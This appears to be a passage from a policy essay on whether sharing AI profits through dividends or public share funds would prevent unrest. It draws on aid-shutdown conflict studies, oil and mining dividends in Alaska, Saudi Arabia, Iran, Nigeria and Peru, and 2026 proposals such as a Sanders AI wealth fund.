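The middle stage is dangerous because people can no longer count on future payments but could still win a revolt. The next stage is peaceful because people are less able to revolt, which lets the elite pay them less. Before AI, the elite had to pay about 9 in half of all years to prevent a revolt, but at the end it needs to pay only a little over 5 in one year out of ten. Data on riots and war deaths would look equally calm in both cases, so calm in a country with an AI dividend would not prove that the dividend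 was working.

Greater wealth alone doesn't change this. If AI made both the affordable payment and the prize ten times larger, every comparison in the table would have the same result.

People might also act before they lose their leverage. Suppose they can threaten revolt every year at the moment, so the promise would be worth 100 if nothing changed. If there is a chance $h$ each year that AI will permanently end their leverage, and the payments with it, the promise is worth

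$$\frac{10}{1 - 0.9(1-h)}$$

A 5 percent chance of withdrawal reduces the promise's value to 69, and a 20 percent chance reduces it to 36. Once people think the chance is higher than one in nine, a revolt worth 50 is the better choice. This is the rapid shift in power that Powell describes, and it could cause unrest while most people still have jobs.

### Would a government look after people it did not need?

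Some writers on AI call this loss of leverage the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the theory that oil wealth can make governments worse. A government funded by taxes on wages has a selfish reason to keep its people educated, healthy and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it would have less reason to do so. The companies would not need to hire people, so they would have less reason to treat them well too, and a dividend would depend mostly on goodwill.

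According to the "gradual disempowerment" argument, people could lose their influence without anyone trying to take it, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. A company that waits for human managers may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and governments and armies face similar competition. Each decision to hand over more work to AI might be sensible, but together these decisions could leave institutions that no longer depend on people or respond to them. Even the small group that the intelligence curse leaves in charge could lose control, and the dividend could shrink without anyone wanting to cut it.

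Pensioners are a good counterexample to the idea that governments look after only the people they need. Few of them work or could fight, yet rich democracies pay them generously, partly because they vote and have younger relatives who care about them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and want the pension system to survive until they do. Their treatment is therefore weaker evidence of what would happen in a society where hardly anyone has economic leverage.

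Sharing would also become cheaper. A basic income that costs 20 percent of today's economy would cost 2 percent of one ten times as large, so even owners who are only slightly generous might be willing to pay for it. But surveillance and automated policing would become more affordable as well.

AI might also give citizens new leverage by helping them organise, trace public money or take officials to court. This would work best if citizens could use systems about as capable as the government's. The loss of their existing leverage would also take time, because soldiers, police officers and technicians can refuse orders as long as the state needs them.

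Both arguments are predictions about institutions that do not exist yet. They still show that a dividend's supporters need to explain why a government would keep paying recipients it no longer needed.

### What happened when American aid stopped

Support that people rely on can stop without warning, as it did in January 2025, when the Trump administration ordered USAID's contractors to stop work. Graham (2026), in *Aid shocks and political conflict*, calculates that over the next six weeks the agency's spending fell to about 3 percent of its usual level. Some payments later resumed, but in March the administration cancelled thousands of contracts.

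Donors often cut aid because of events in the recipient country, but this decision came from American domestic politics, so researchers could isolate its effects unusually well.

*Aiding peace or conflict?*, by Rohner, Sunde and colleagues (*Science*, May 2026), compared 870 African regions from March 2024 to November 2025. It measured each region's reliance on USAID by the aid the region had received between 2017 and 2020. Conflict rose in the regions that had received the most aid, relative to those that had received little or none.

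*Development Aid as Security Policy?*, an article the researchers wrote for the British defence think tank RUSI, compares a region at the 75th percentile of American aid per person with a region that received none. After the shutdown, the aided region had a relative increase of 10.6 percent in conflict events, 6.9 percent in battles and 9.3 percent in battle deaths. Harris Public Policy (2026), the University of Chicago school where co-author Austin Wright works, reported a 12.3 percent increase in conflict events. That figure comes from a second method, which follows the effect over time. Using that method, the researchers also found no sign that conflict trends in the regions already differed before the shutdown.

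These effects are surprisingly large for the amount of aid involved. According to HEC Lausanne's *USAID shutdown has fuelled violence in Africa* (2026), a region needed only $251 of recorded aid per 1,000 people, or about 25 cents each, to be in the top quarter by aid. But the records are incomplete. *The Economic Impact of the USAID Shutdown* (Nicolini and Sabatini, 2026) uses the same database and finds about $2.5 billion of aid a year for all of Africa, while USAID had recently been spending around $8 billion a year in sub-Saharan Africa alone. Aid also reaches people unevenly, so most residents of a region may have lost nothing while a clinic's staff lost their salaries and a refugee camp lost its food.

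About 300,000 residents of Kenya's Kakuma refugee camp relied on food and services that USAID paid for. After food distributions shrank, refugees protested in July 2025, throwing rocks and setting fires, and one person died. Wright told NPR that the study captured exactly this kind of incident (Michigan Public, *A study investigates*, 2026).

### Why stopping aid is not the reverse of starting it

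Rohner and colleagues explain the increase with the two forces that Dube and Vargas found in Colombia. When aid stops, wages and services disappear quickly, so people give up less by fighting, while territory, political power and much of the infrastructure are still there to fight over. Protests and riots increased almost immediately, and battles and violence against civilians grew over the following months.

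Under this explanation, suddenly stopping aid can cause violence even if the aid never reduced violence overall. Suppose aid prevents two attacks a month by giving people work, but causes two others by giving armed groups something to fight over, so it has no net effect. If the aid ends and the jobs vanish immediately, but the vehicles and warehouses the groups fight over last another year, there will be two extra attacks a month for that year. Violence then returns to its old level.

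Sunde made the same distinction in LMU's *Canceling development aid can exacerbate conflicts* (2026), noting that the study does not show whether aid helps avoid conflict. The study therefore can't settle the disagreement over Zürcher's tally, and it is not evidence that a larger dividend would bring more peace. It does give reason to worry about starting a dividend that a government may not be able to sustain.

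A planned ending might do less harm than a sudden one. Niger's cash payments had a two-year term, and the extra violence there subsided after the payments ended. When USAID's funding stopped, its partners had no time to find other donors, and their staff had no time to look for other work.

### How far to trust the USAID results

Two other studies of the shutdown also found more fighting, but they disagree about how much, what kind and for how long.

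| | Rohner and colleagues | Graham | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places compared | 870 regions in Africa | Areas within 19 aid-dependent countries with recent conflict | 44 countries in sub-Saharan Africa |
| Main result | 10.6 percent more conflict events | 40 percent more violent events | 12 percent more battles, but no clear change in conflict overall |
| Protests and riots | Increased | Increased | No clear change |
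| Duration | Lasted through the ten months studied | Faded after about six months | Battles rose early, and militia attacks on civilians rose later |

Graham's estimate is probably the largest because it covers only countries that already had armed conflict and depended heavily on aid. *Aid, Interrupted* (Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava 2026) compares whole countries, so an increase in violence in a few heavily aided regions could disappear in the national total. Its battle result is also less persuasive because it examines many types of violence, some of which will appear to change by chance. Graham reduced this problem by registering the hypothesis and analysis in advance.

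All three studies examine the same event, so they are less independent than they look. If something else in early 2025 made aid-dependent places more violent, it could bias all three results. Zia Mehrabi, a food-security researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Grist that the *Science* paper did not adequately separate the loss of USAID from other American cuts made at the same time. Mehrabi reanalysed the data and remained unconvinced. Andy Solow, a statistician at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, told NPR that the results were convincing, though conflict can spread between regions and make events look more independent than they are.

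Armed groups could also have moved from unaided regions to aided ones, which would exaggerate the effect, as displacement may have done in the Philippine cash trial. Rohner and colleagues raise this problem about small trials, but comparing 870 regions doesn't entirely avoid it.

Satellite images support the first step in their explanation. Nicolini and Sabatini found that night-time lights dimmed within ten kilometres of USAID project sites after the shutdown, but not 25 kilometres away. Some of the dimming may have come from empty project offices, but the pattern fits a loss of local business and wages.

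Graham suggests that some armed groups had a different motive. They concluded that losing the aid had weakened the government, but that it might soon find other donors. Any deal would last only until the government recovered, so they attacked while they had the advantage. Tan and colleagues similarly propose that if governments had been using aid to keep militias quiet, the shutdown ended the future payments that made restraint worthwhile. In the earlier example, this is like cutting a promise worth 55 or 100 to the 10 that the elite pays today.

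None of these researchers observed such a bargain, and lost wages can explain many of the same attacks. Graham found that violence faded soon after most projects resumed, which fits both explanations.

Citizens could vote against their own government if it cut an AI dividend, an option that Africans did not have when American politicians cut their aid. The USAID shutdown is a closer precedent for countries that would depend on a share of foreign AI profits, because another country's election or a company's change of strategy could suddenly end those payments.

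### Making a promise harder to break

A promise can prevent a revolt even if the government can sometimes break it. In the example, a public that could threaten revolt one year in ten valued the promise at 19. If some safeguard also made the government pay in half of the other years, the promise would be worth about 60, more than the 50 the public would get from a revolt.

However, a government that repeals a law rarely brings it back the next year. If the government pays a dividend of 10 every year until repeal, and the chance of repeal is 20 percent each year, the dividend is worth only 36, by the same calculation as for a public that might permanently lose its leverage. Reducing the yearly chance of repeal to 5 percent nearly doubles the value to 69, even though the payment stays the same.

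| Safeguard | What a government must do to stop the payments | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entitlement | Pass a new law | The next majority can do it |
| Individual ownership | Confiscate the shares or tax away the income | People may sell their shares |
| Constitutional rule | Amend the constitution or defy it | A badly designed rule is hard to correct |
| Political rights | Survive the next election or rig it | A majority can cut off a minority |

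A legal entitlement lets people sue for a missed payment. It protects them more if it has no expiry date, because opponents have to win a vote to end it. A programme that needs renewal can lapse, as Trade Adjustment Assistance did.

Individual ownership makes cuts look like theft, which may deter politicians more than the law does. But a government could leave everyone's shares alone and tax the dividends at 100 percent. People who needed cash could also sell their shares early and have no stake left when AI profits grew. A ban on sales would prevent this, though the shares would then be closer to a legal entitlement than to ordinary property.

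A constitutional guarantee is harder to withdraw because changing it usually takes more than a simple majority. But it has to cover the payments themselves. Alaska's constitution protects its fund's savings without guaranteeing the annual payment. The guarantee also has to allow for bad years. If it promises a fixed sum, a slump in AI profits could make the payments unaffordable. If it promises a share of each year's profits, the payments shrink in the same slump in which people may lose their jobs. Averaging profits over several years reduces the drop. If a fund earns 100 a year for four years and then 60, a payment tied to the latest year's profits falls by 40 percent, while one tied to the five-year average falls by 8 percent.

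Political rights cover situations that lawmakers did not foresee. Voters can restore a payment, raise it or replace it with something better. This is why the vote was worth more than a promise of money in Acemoglu and Robinson's account. The vote gives less protection to people who are always outvoted, such as those in a small region or an unpopular ethnic group, and none to residents who can't vote.

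The USAID studies offer some evidence that political institutions matter. Rohner and colleagues found a smaller increase in conflict in countries with stronger limits on the power of the president or prime minister. Wright cites Nigeria, which added $200 million to its health budget, and South Africa, which helped cover gaps in HIV treatment. Tan and colleagues found that the extra violence occurred mainly in countries with weak state capacity and high corruption. According to Nicolini and Sabatini, severe hunger increased about 14 times as much in less democratic countries.

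Countries with better institutions tend to differ in other ways, including how much money they have to replace lost aid. These results also show institutions reducing the harm after someone else broke a promise, which leaves open whether they can stop a government from breaking its own.

Every safeguard in the table relies on judges, officials and soldiers who will obey the law when a ruler does not. If AI replaces many of them, the safeguards will depend on whom the AI systems obey. A court could order the government to resume payments, but the order would achieve little if the government controlled the payment software and the automated police.

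The best time to secure these protections is while the state still needs its people, but that is also when people may see the least need for protection. In the example, a public that can threaten revolt every year is content with a promise of cash, because the elite will have to keep it. Once the public can credibly threaten revolt only one year in ten, it needs a guarantee but has few chances to demand one. A generous early dividend could make this worse if it persuaded people to stop asking for more permanent protections.

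## What oil and mineral dividends did to politics

Governments funded mainly by oil need their people's work and taxes less, and the same might be true of a government funded by AI profits. Some oil governments have shared the money anyway, either on principle or because they feared an uprising.

Oil income resembles AI income mainly because it takes so few workers to produce. A few companies or ministries receive enormous sums, and most citizens get a share only if the government gives them one. When the oil price rises, there is more money to fight over but few new jobs. This is why higher oil prices increased violence in Colombia, while higher coffee prices reduced it. But oil and AI differ in ways that affect how a government could share the money.

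| | Oil | AI | Effect on a dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | An oil field can't move | Companies can build their next data centre abroad and shift profits there | AI is harder to tax heavily |
| Supply | Runs out | Doesn't run out, but chips and models go out of date | Less reason to save for later, more need to keep investing |
| Origin | Nobody made it | Companies built it, with help from public research and other people's writing | Owners have a stronger case for keeping the profits |

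### Why oil can protect rulers and also start wars

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil and has little need to tax its people. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed research on how oil affects politics and found good evidence that it helps authoritarian governments stay in power, yet also helps start civil wars.

The usual explanation for the first effect is that oil lets a ruler spend generously while keeping taxes low. People who pay a new tax often demand a say in how the government spends it, while people who receive a subsidy have less reason to. Ross describes an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia in which a taxation treatment led people to monitor officials more closely, but a windfall treatment did not. Comparisons between countries give this explanation only fragile support. Oil money may also pay for police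 and keep the army loyal, and it gives a ruler more reason to resist leaving office.

After 1979, countries without oil were almost three times as likely to become democracies as countries with it, though the cause is less clear than the pattern. Dictatorship is unlikely to have caused the oil wealth, because companies explore and drill less in undemocratic and violent countries.

Before 1980 oil made no such difference. Ross argues that foreign companies kept much of the profit until developing countries nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s, which gave rulers the money to spend. AI profits now go mostly to private companies, as oil profits once did. If a government nationalised those companies to fund a dividend, or gave its ministers control of a fund that owned most of them, it would repeat the step that seems to have made oil so useful to dictators.

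Established democracies may be safer. Some studies in the review find that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and a few suggest that it weakens only poor or badly run ones. However, windfalls seem to help elected politicians keep their jobs. All seven local studies that Ross cites found this, in places including Brazil, India and the United States. In Brazil the advantage lasted for only one election cycle, but the money also increased corruption. When federal transfers to a town rose by 10 percent, the corruption that auditors found there rose by 10 to 12 percentage points.

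The evidence on civil war is more disputed. Lei and Michaels, whose work Ross discusses, estimated that discovering a giant oil field raised the chance of armed conflict by 5 to 8 percentage points, from about 10 percent. Some other comparisons of whole countries find little or no link. The results are more consistent when researchers account for how much oil there is, where it is and who lives there.

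The risk of war first rises with resource wealth and then falls. Suppose a rebellion costs 10 and has a one-in-five chance of capturing a country's oil income. Rebels can then expect to gain from fighting only if that income exceeds 50. Suppose also that the government can spend up to half of its oil income on defending itself, and that it costs 100 to buy off its rivals and equip an army no rebel could beat. It can afford this once the income reaches 200. War is then likely only when oil income is between 50 and 200, and the richest oil states are both peaceful and hard to overthrow.

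Oil on land appears to raise the risk of war substantially, while oil under the sea has no reliable effect. Both make the national government a richer prize, so Ross concludes that at least part of the danger comes from how oil on land helps rebels, who can extort money from companies on their territory or demand independence for the region that has the oil. The risk is greater where that region is poorer than the rest of the country and home to an ethnic group with little power, and it applies mainly to low- and middle-income countries.

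Both effects can also occur together in one country. A separatist war in a distant oil region may last for years without threatening the ruler in the capital.

By these standards, AI profits look more like offshore oil. Guerrillas can't tap a software company's revenue the way they can tap a pipeline, and the countries likely to earn the most are already rich. The effect on rulers seems more worrying, particularly where elections and courts are already weak.

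### Alaska's yearly argument

Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 to save some of the state's oil income, and the fund has paid residents a dividend since 1982. Bohrer (2025), in *Alaskans get money every year from the state’s oil wealth fund*, puts its value at $83 billion. The constitution protects the savings but lets the legislature spend the earnings, which pay for equal cheques to most residents, including children.

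Alaskans have defended the dividend for decades. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent opposed using part of the fund's earnings, after paying dividends, to help balance the state budget (Ballotpedia, *Alaska Permanent Fund to Balance State Budget Advisory Question (1999)*). In Harstad's (2017) *Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters*, 84 percent of 1,004 voters agreed that residents, as the fund's owners, were entitled to equal shares of its earnings. Nearly three-quarters thought that even millionaires should get the payment. To pay for government services, 58 percent preferred a state sales or income tax, and 27 percent preferred using the fund.

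A group that campaigns for cash payments commissioned that survey, so the questions may have favored its position. Support also depends on the alternative. After hearing arguments on both sides, 55 percent of respondents in a 2019 poll described by Alaska Public Media (2019) opposed using dividend money for government services, and 44 percent supported it.

The dividend's popularity has kept it alive but has not protected its size. A formula based on the fund's investment returns used to set the payment. In 2016, after a slump in oil prices, Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of the money. The payment would have been an estimated $2,052 without the veto, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Gov. Walker's veto cuts Alaska Permanent Fund dividends to $1,022* (2016). The state supreme court upheld the veto in 2017, ruling that the legislature's use of the fund's income is "subject to normal appropriation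 and veto budgetary processes", according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*. Lawmakers then abandoned the formula, and since 2018 they have also used the fund's earnings to help balance the budget, which voters had rejected in 1999.

Alaska's legislature now argues about the size of the dividend every year. In April 2026 a House committee proposed about $3,800 per person, which would have used nearly half of the state's $3 billion reserve and needed a three-quarters vote in both chambers. KYUK's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026) reports that the House's fallback was $1,500 and that Senate leaders preferred $1,000. KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026) reports that the House chose $1,500 by 21 votes to 19, with the majority and minority caucuses on opposite sides. The Senate's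 figure won, and nearly 600,000 people were due to receive $1,000 plus a $200 energy payment, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

For that many people, the difference between $1,000 and $3,800 comes to about $1.7 billion. The contest model predicts a struggle over any large sum that politicians can reassign, and Alaska's politicians can reassign this one every year.

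Walker, running for governor again, made two different proposals for the dividend within a few months. He first proposed abolishing it after a final payment of $10,000 to each eligible Alaskan (KYUK, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*, 2026). By August, in an interview with KMXT (2026), he was proposing to pool all of the state's revenue from oil, mining, timber and fishing and spend half on dividends, with a minimum payment of $1,000. The second plan would replace bargaining over the dividend with a formula, but lawmakers have already abandoned one formula.

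Alaska is good evidence that an equal payment to residents can last for more than 40 years in a democracy, and that people will keep arguing about it. They argue through elections, courts and committee votes, and nobody loses the dividend because of the side they take. Alaska provides almost no evidence about how such payments affect violence, because the state had no armed movement for the money to calm.

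### Money and force in Saudi Arabia and Iran

Saudi Arabia spent far more per person than Alaska and allowed far less political debate. In February and March 2011, after uprisings had toppled the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, public-sector pay, unemployment benefits and other programmes. This was roughly $7,000 per citizen, though much of it was for building homes over several years.

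Between the two main announcements, the Interior Ministry banned demonstrations. On the day activists had chosen for a mass protest, police filled the streets of Riyadh and hardly anyone came. The spending plans themselves included 60,000 new jobs in the security services.

The monarchy survived, as we would expect of a state at the very rich end of Ross's curve. Protests continued in the Eastern Province, which has most of the country's oil and much of its Shia minority, and some protesters died in clashes with the police. A share of the national wealth may do little to calm a group that objects to how the state treats it. Elsewhere in the country, nobody can tell how much the money helped keep the peace, because the government also imposed the ban and deployed the police within weeks of it.

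Iran's payments are closer to an AI dividend in one respect, because they compensated people for a loss. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the prices of fuel and other subsidised goods, and began paying most of the population 455,000 rials per person a month, then worth about $45. It deposited the first payments in people's bank accounts before prices rose and let them withdraw the money when the increases took effect, and the change caused little unrest.

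The payment then stayed at 455,000 rials while prices rose, and inflation passed 30 percent a year. At that rate a fixed payment loses more than half of its buying power in three years:

$$\frac{1}{1.3^3} = 0.46$$

A government can therefore pay exactly what it promised and still take away most of the benefit by letting inflation erode it. Any dividend that the law sets as a sum of money without linking it to prices has this weakness.

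In November 2019 the government raised petrol prices again, this time overnight and before paying any new compensation. Protests spread across the country, and security forces killed hundreds of people.

Paying people first may have helped keep the peace in 2010, but many Iranians may also have been too frightened to march, because the state had crushed a mass protest movement only the year before. By 2019 American sanctions had also helped to cause a deep recession, so people had more to be angry about than petrol. Compensating people before they lose anything is probably still wise, since it gives them some proof that the money exists.

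### Paying the fighters in the Niger Delta

Nigeria paid the people who had been fighting. Militants in the Niger Delta, the centre of the country's oil industry, had spent years bombing pipelines and kidnapping oil workers. Many people there complained that they lived with the pollution while others got the money. In 2009 the government offered an amnesty, and fighters who gave up their weapons could get training and 65,000 naira a month, or about $430. That was more than three times the minimum wage Nigeria set two years later. The programme eventually enrolled around 30,000 people.

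Attacks fell sharply and oil production recovered. The stipends were a bargain for the government, at least in the short run, costing roughly $155 million a year for 30,000 people. If peace allowed companies to pump an extra 500,000 barrels a day and oil sold for $80 a barrel, the extra oil would be worth $40 million a day, and four days of it would pay for a year of stipends.

The payments gave fighters a reason not to return to the militants, since they risked losing their stipends if they did. But the amnesty rewarded people for having fought, while neighbours who stayed peaceful got nothing. A government that compensated only the workers who sabotaged data centres would have the same problem.

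The peace lasted only while the government kept funding the amnesty. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed and a new government had cut the amnesty's budget, a group called the Niger Delta Avengers bombed pipelines and pushed oil output to its lowest level in decades. The government later restored the funding. Ross cites a model by Fearon that fits these events. In that model, when a state depends on a resource with a volatile price, its strength rises and falls with that price, and people in the producing region have little reason to trust promises it makes in a weak year.

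The stipends probably reduced violence for several years, although the fighters' commanders also received lucrative contracts to guard the pipelines they had once attacked. The payments did much less to resolve the political dispute, because they left the pollution and the division of oil revenue largely unchanged.

### Sharing mining revenue in Peru

Arellano-Yanguas (2011) found in *Aggravating the Resource Curse* that Peru made local political conflict worse by giving poor and neglected regions more of the money from the mining boom of the 2000s. The policy seems sensible if resource wealth is most dangerous in those regions.

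Under a system called the *canon minero*, Peru's central government returns part of mining companies' income tax to the areas where they earned their profits. In 2004 it began sending more of the money to the towns and provinces nearest the mines. Mining companies supported the change, partly because they hoped it would calm growing unrest. Arellano Yanguas (2008) reports in *Canon minero and conflicts in Peru*, a draft research summary, that the transfers were about $125 million when politicians planned the new rules. Mineral prices then rose, and the transfers grew twelvefold in three years. By 2007, six of the country's 25 regions, with only 16 percent of the population, received more than two-thirds of the money.

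Conflict grew too. Peru's ombudsman counted 35 open disputes in mid-2007, up from six a year earlier, and 21 of the 35 directly concerned mining (Arellano-Yanguas, 2008, *A Thoroughly Modern Resource Curse?*). To test whether the transfers were responsible, the paper's draft summary scores conflict in each region from the ombudsman's monthly reports, with three points for an active dispute and one for a dormant one. In 2005 poverty predicted a region's score and the transfers did not, but by 2007 the transfers were the most important factor.

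Fieldwork in the mining regions found that residents protested because local governments were unable to spend mining revenue efficiently, and that municipalities challenged regional governments over how they divided it. Towns fought over boundaries because a mine inside a town's limits brought it revenue. In two areas, unskilled municipal labourers earned more than teachers and police officers, which also led to protests. Some communities near working mines threatened to oppose them mainly to get jobs or compensation from the company.

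The bargaining with companies makes the statistics hard to interpret. The transfers came out of mining profits, so the regions that received the most also had the most profitable companies to protest against. Arellano Yanguas accepts that this explains part of the link between transfers and conflict. Orihuela, Pérez and Huaroto (2019) repeated the analysis over a longer period in *Do Fiscal Windfalls Increase Mining Conflicts?* and found that the result depended on the years covered and how they defined the variables. I trust the fieldwork more than the regressions here, because a quarrel over who gets a transfer could hardly have happened without the transfer.

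Better local government might have prevented some of the conflict. Sexton (2019), in *Unpacking the Local Resource Curse*, found that sudden, visible pollution led Peruvians to protest while slow, less noticeable pollution did not, and that well-run local governments could reduce conflict by limiting pollution and improving compensation. Most mining areas seem to have gained little from the money they received. *Local politics, conflict and development in Peruvian mining regions* (Arellano-Yanguas, 2011), a doctoral thesis, found that economic and welfare indicators improved no more in the places with the largest transfers per person than in the rest of the country.

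The Peruvian disputes were mostly far less severe than civil war. The ombudsman defines conflict to include property damage and blocked roads as well as threats to life, so the count mixes violence with disruptive protest. The disputes still suggest a risk for governments that might offer towns a share of the revenue from local data centres. Such a share could win over some residents but start arguments about which towns qualify and how their mayors spend the money.

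### How to read a quiet country

Peru had more protests than Saudi Arabia, partly because Peruvians could protest legally. Comparing countries by their number of protests can therefore make repression look like successful sharing of wealth.

Suppose 30 percent of the people in each of two countries are angry with the government. In the first country, protest is legal and one angry person in ten marches. A dividend then halves the number of angry people, so the share of the population marching falls from 3 percent to 1.5 percent. The second government pays no dividend and arrests protesters, so only one angry person in a hundred marches, or 0.3 percent of the population. Someone who counted only marchers would think the second government had done five times better, even though it had twice as many angry citizens.

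Asking people directly is a better measure only if they can answer safely, which is why Lyall and colleagues used a hidden spinner in Kandahar. It also helps to see what happens to recipients who oppose the government. An Alaskan can campaign against the governor and still collect the dividend, whereas a Saudi who organised a march in 2011 risked prison even though the king had promised to spend money on housing.

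## The proposals for sharing AI wealth, tested against the evidence

Politicians and AI companies have proposed several ways to share AI profits with the public. The proposed stakes range from half of the American AI industry to a few percent of one company, and the plans differ as much over who would control the shares as over how much people would get.

### What is on offer

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would tax large AI companies in shares instead of cash. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more to a public wealth fund. The fund would then own half of the company, and each existing investor's percentage stake would halve. The tax would apply to businesses with more than $200 million in annual sales from data centres, AI chips, advanced robots or large AI models. Companies that also did other things would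 have to split off their AI business first.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current share prices. An annual payout of 5 percent would give everyone in the country slightly more than $1,000. The bill has been in committee since the day Sanders introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), and it will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027. Passage was always unlikely under Republican control, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) noted.

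President Trump is also interested in public stakes in AI companies. In June he told reporters about "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public". Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out that no legal mechanism for this existed. But the administration has bought into other industries. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, counts 30 deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, including stakes in Intel and U.S. Steel. Any income goes to the government, and Schena knows of no rule that would direct income from AI stakes to people who lose work.

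OpenAI proposed its own public wealth fund in April 2026. In the version Fortune (2026) describes, companies would donate the shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing, although Congress would probably have to authorise it. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) then carried a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. At a valuation of $850 billion, that stake would be worth about $125 per American, and paying out 5 percent of its value each year would give each person about $6 annually.

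A payment of $6 a year is too small to dissuade anyone from rioting. Sanders's $1,000 is more substantial, but OpenResearch's trial gave people that much every month and their politics barely changed. At these sizes, both plans would change who controls AI companies more than what citizens have to lose. Sanders and the industry also disagree most about control. Sanders told NPR, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "was not enthusiastic" about the 50 percent plan.

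Other proposals give fewer details. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He suggests a UBI funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains, or investment accounts for everyone. In Britain, Byrne wants a National AI Dividend Fund to help build AI infrastructure and share the wealth from it. Such a fund would need money to invest before it could pay anyone, whereas Sanders's fund would get its shares free.

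The oldest of these proposals is the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by AI companies to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous relative to the world economy. Researchers at the University of Oxford proposed it in 2020. A company might agree to this early because it would probably never have to pay. But any company that did have to pay would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, so the promise could be hard to enforce.

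### Where the $1,000 would come from

The Senate bill would not allow payments that force the fund to sell shares. Sanders said the money would come from company dividends, and acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable. For the fund's $7 trillion of shares to produce $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out 5 percent of their value each year, half to the fund and half to other shareholders. If they paid 1 percent, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 per person.

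The bill would also make raising money more expensive for companies. Whenever a company issued new shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number, so that the public kept its half. Selling 10 new shares would therefore dilute existing owners as much as selling 20 does today. Data centres cost a lot to build, so some companies would probably build fewer. Sanders might not mind, since the bill is partly meant to let the public slow AI down, but slower growth would also mean smaller payments.

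### What the polls can tell us

Most Americans say they support transferring 50 percent of AI companies' stock to a public fund. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), support was 69 percent among the half of respondents who were told only that a senator had proposed the plan, and 64 percent among the half who were told the senator was Sanders. With about 850 people in each half, that gap could be due to chance. The effect on Republicans looks larger. In *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), Verasight reports that 59 percent of Republicans supported the plan when Sanders wasn't named, compared with 48 percent when he was.

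These figures probably overstate how much people want the fund. Respondents had to support or oppose it and couldn't say they didn't know. Verasight did offer that kind of option when the same survey asked whom to trust on AI safety, and 56 percent chose it. Only about a fifth of respondents strongly supported the unnamed senator's plan.

Another Verasight poll, taken earlier in June, let people choose as many policies as they liked from a list. *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports that 39.9 percent chose a dividend funded by taxes on AI companies and data centres, 37.3 percent chose free retraining, and 36.3 percent chose easier access to unemployment benefits. Those three are too close to rank. About 18 percent wanted to ban AI, and a dividend is unlikely to satisfy many of them.

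These polls suggest that a dividend would have supporters in both parties from the start, which might make it harder for a later government to abolish. They don't measure how people would feel after years of payments, or whether the payments would make them less likely to protest.

### Why it matters which companies the public owns

In the model by Growiec and colleagues, hardware eventually earns nearly all income once AI can do people's jobs. Software is cheap to copy and soon becomes plentiful, but every copy needs chips or a robot to run on. A "token tax" on the use of AI models would therefore raise a shrinking share of national income. A 50 percent tax on software income would raise 10 percent of national income if software earned 20 percent of it, but only half a percent if software's share fell to 1 percent.

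This is an argument for owning a broad range of companies. Sanders's fund would include chip makers, robot makers and data centre operators, while a stake in OpenAI alone would depend on one developer continuing to profit from its models. But Growiec and colleagues expect software's share of income to rise sharply for a while before hardware becomes scarce, so a stake in a developer could pay well in the early years. They also leave monopoly power largely out of their model. If two or three companies had the only AI models worth using, they could keep charging high prices, and software might retain a large share of income for much longer.

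Growiec and colleagues favour either UBC or a UBI funded by a tax on capital. In the short run, the two can give people identical incomes. Suppose one person in a group of ten owns all the machines, which earn 100, and nobody has any other income. Taxing those earnings at 30 percent and sharing the revenue equally leaves the owner with 73 and each of the others with 3. Dividing 30 percent of the shares equally among the ten people gives the same result.

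Once the machines earn 1,000, people who own the shares get 30 each without a new law. People on a UBI get 30 only if the government has tied the payment to capital income; otherwise they still get 3. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby against that link. Those owners could also move their capital abroad to avoid the tax, whereas shareholders usually keep their claim on a company when it moves.

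### From less inequality to less conflict

Growiec and colleagues study inequality, and less inequality doesn't automatically mean less conflict. In their model, an equal payment to everyone cancels out, as it does in the labourer's choice about joining a rebellion. It leaves the differences between people's incomes unchanged, so by itself it doesn't reduce the variance, their measure of inequality. Taxing the rich to fund the payment narrows those differences.

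Narrowing the gap doesn't necessarily make anyone less willing to fight, because people could keep collecting the money even if they joined a gang.

Spreading ownership could reduce conflict in other ways. In the contest model, rivals put fewer resources into fighting when citizens securely own most of the wealth at stake. If AI's owners came mainly from one region or ethnic group, giving everyone shares would also reduce inequality between groups, which has a better-supported link to civil war than inequality between individuals.

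Both effects give some reason to prefer UBC to a tax-funded UBI, even when the two policies produce the same incomes. Under the UBI, a few owners keep the companies and the political influence that comes with them, and the government has to collect the money every year, so each budget is a new opportunity to fight over it. Shareholders can receive their income without a budget vote, although a hostile government could still tax it away.

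### Five designs compared

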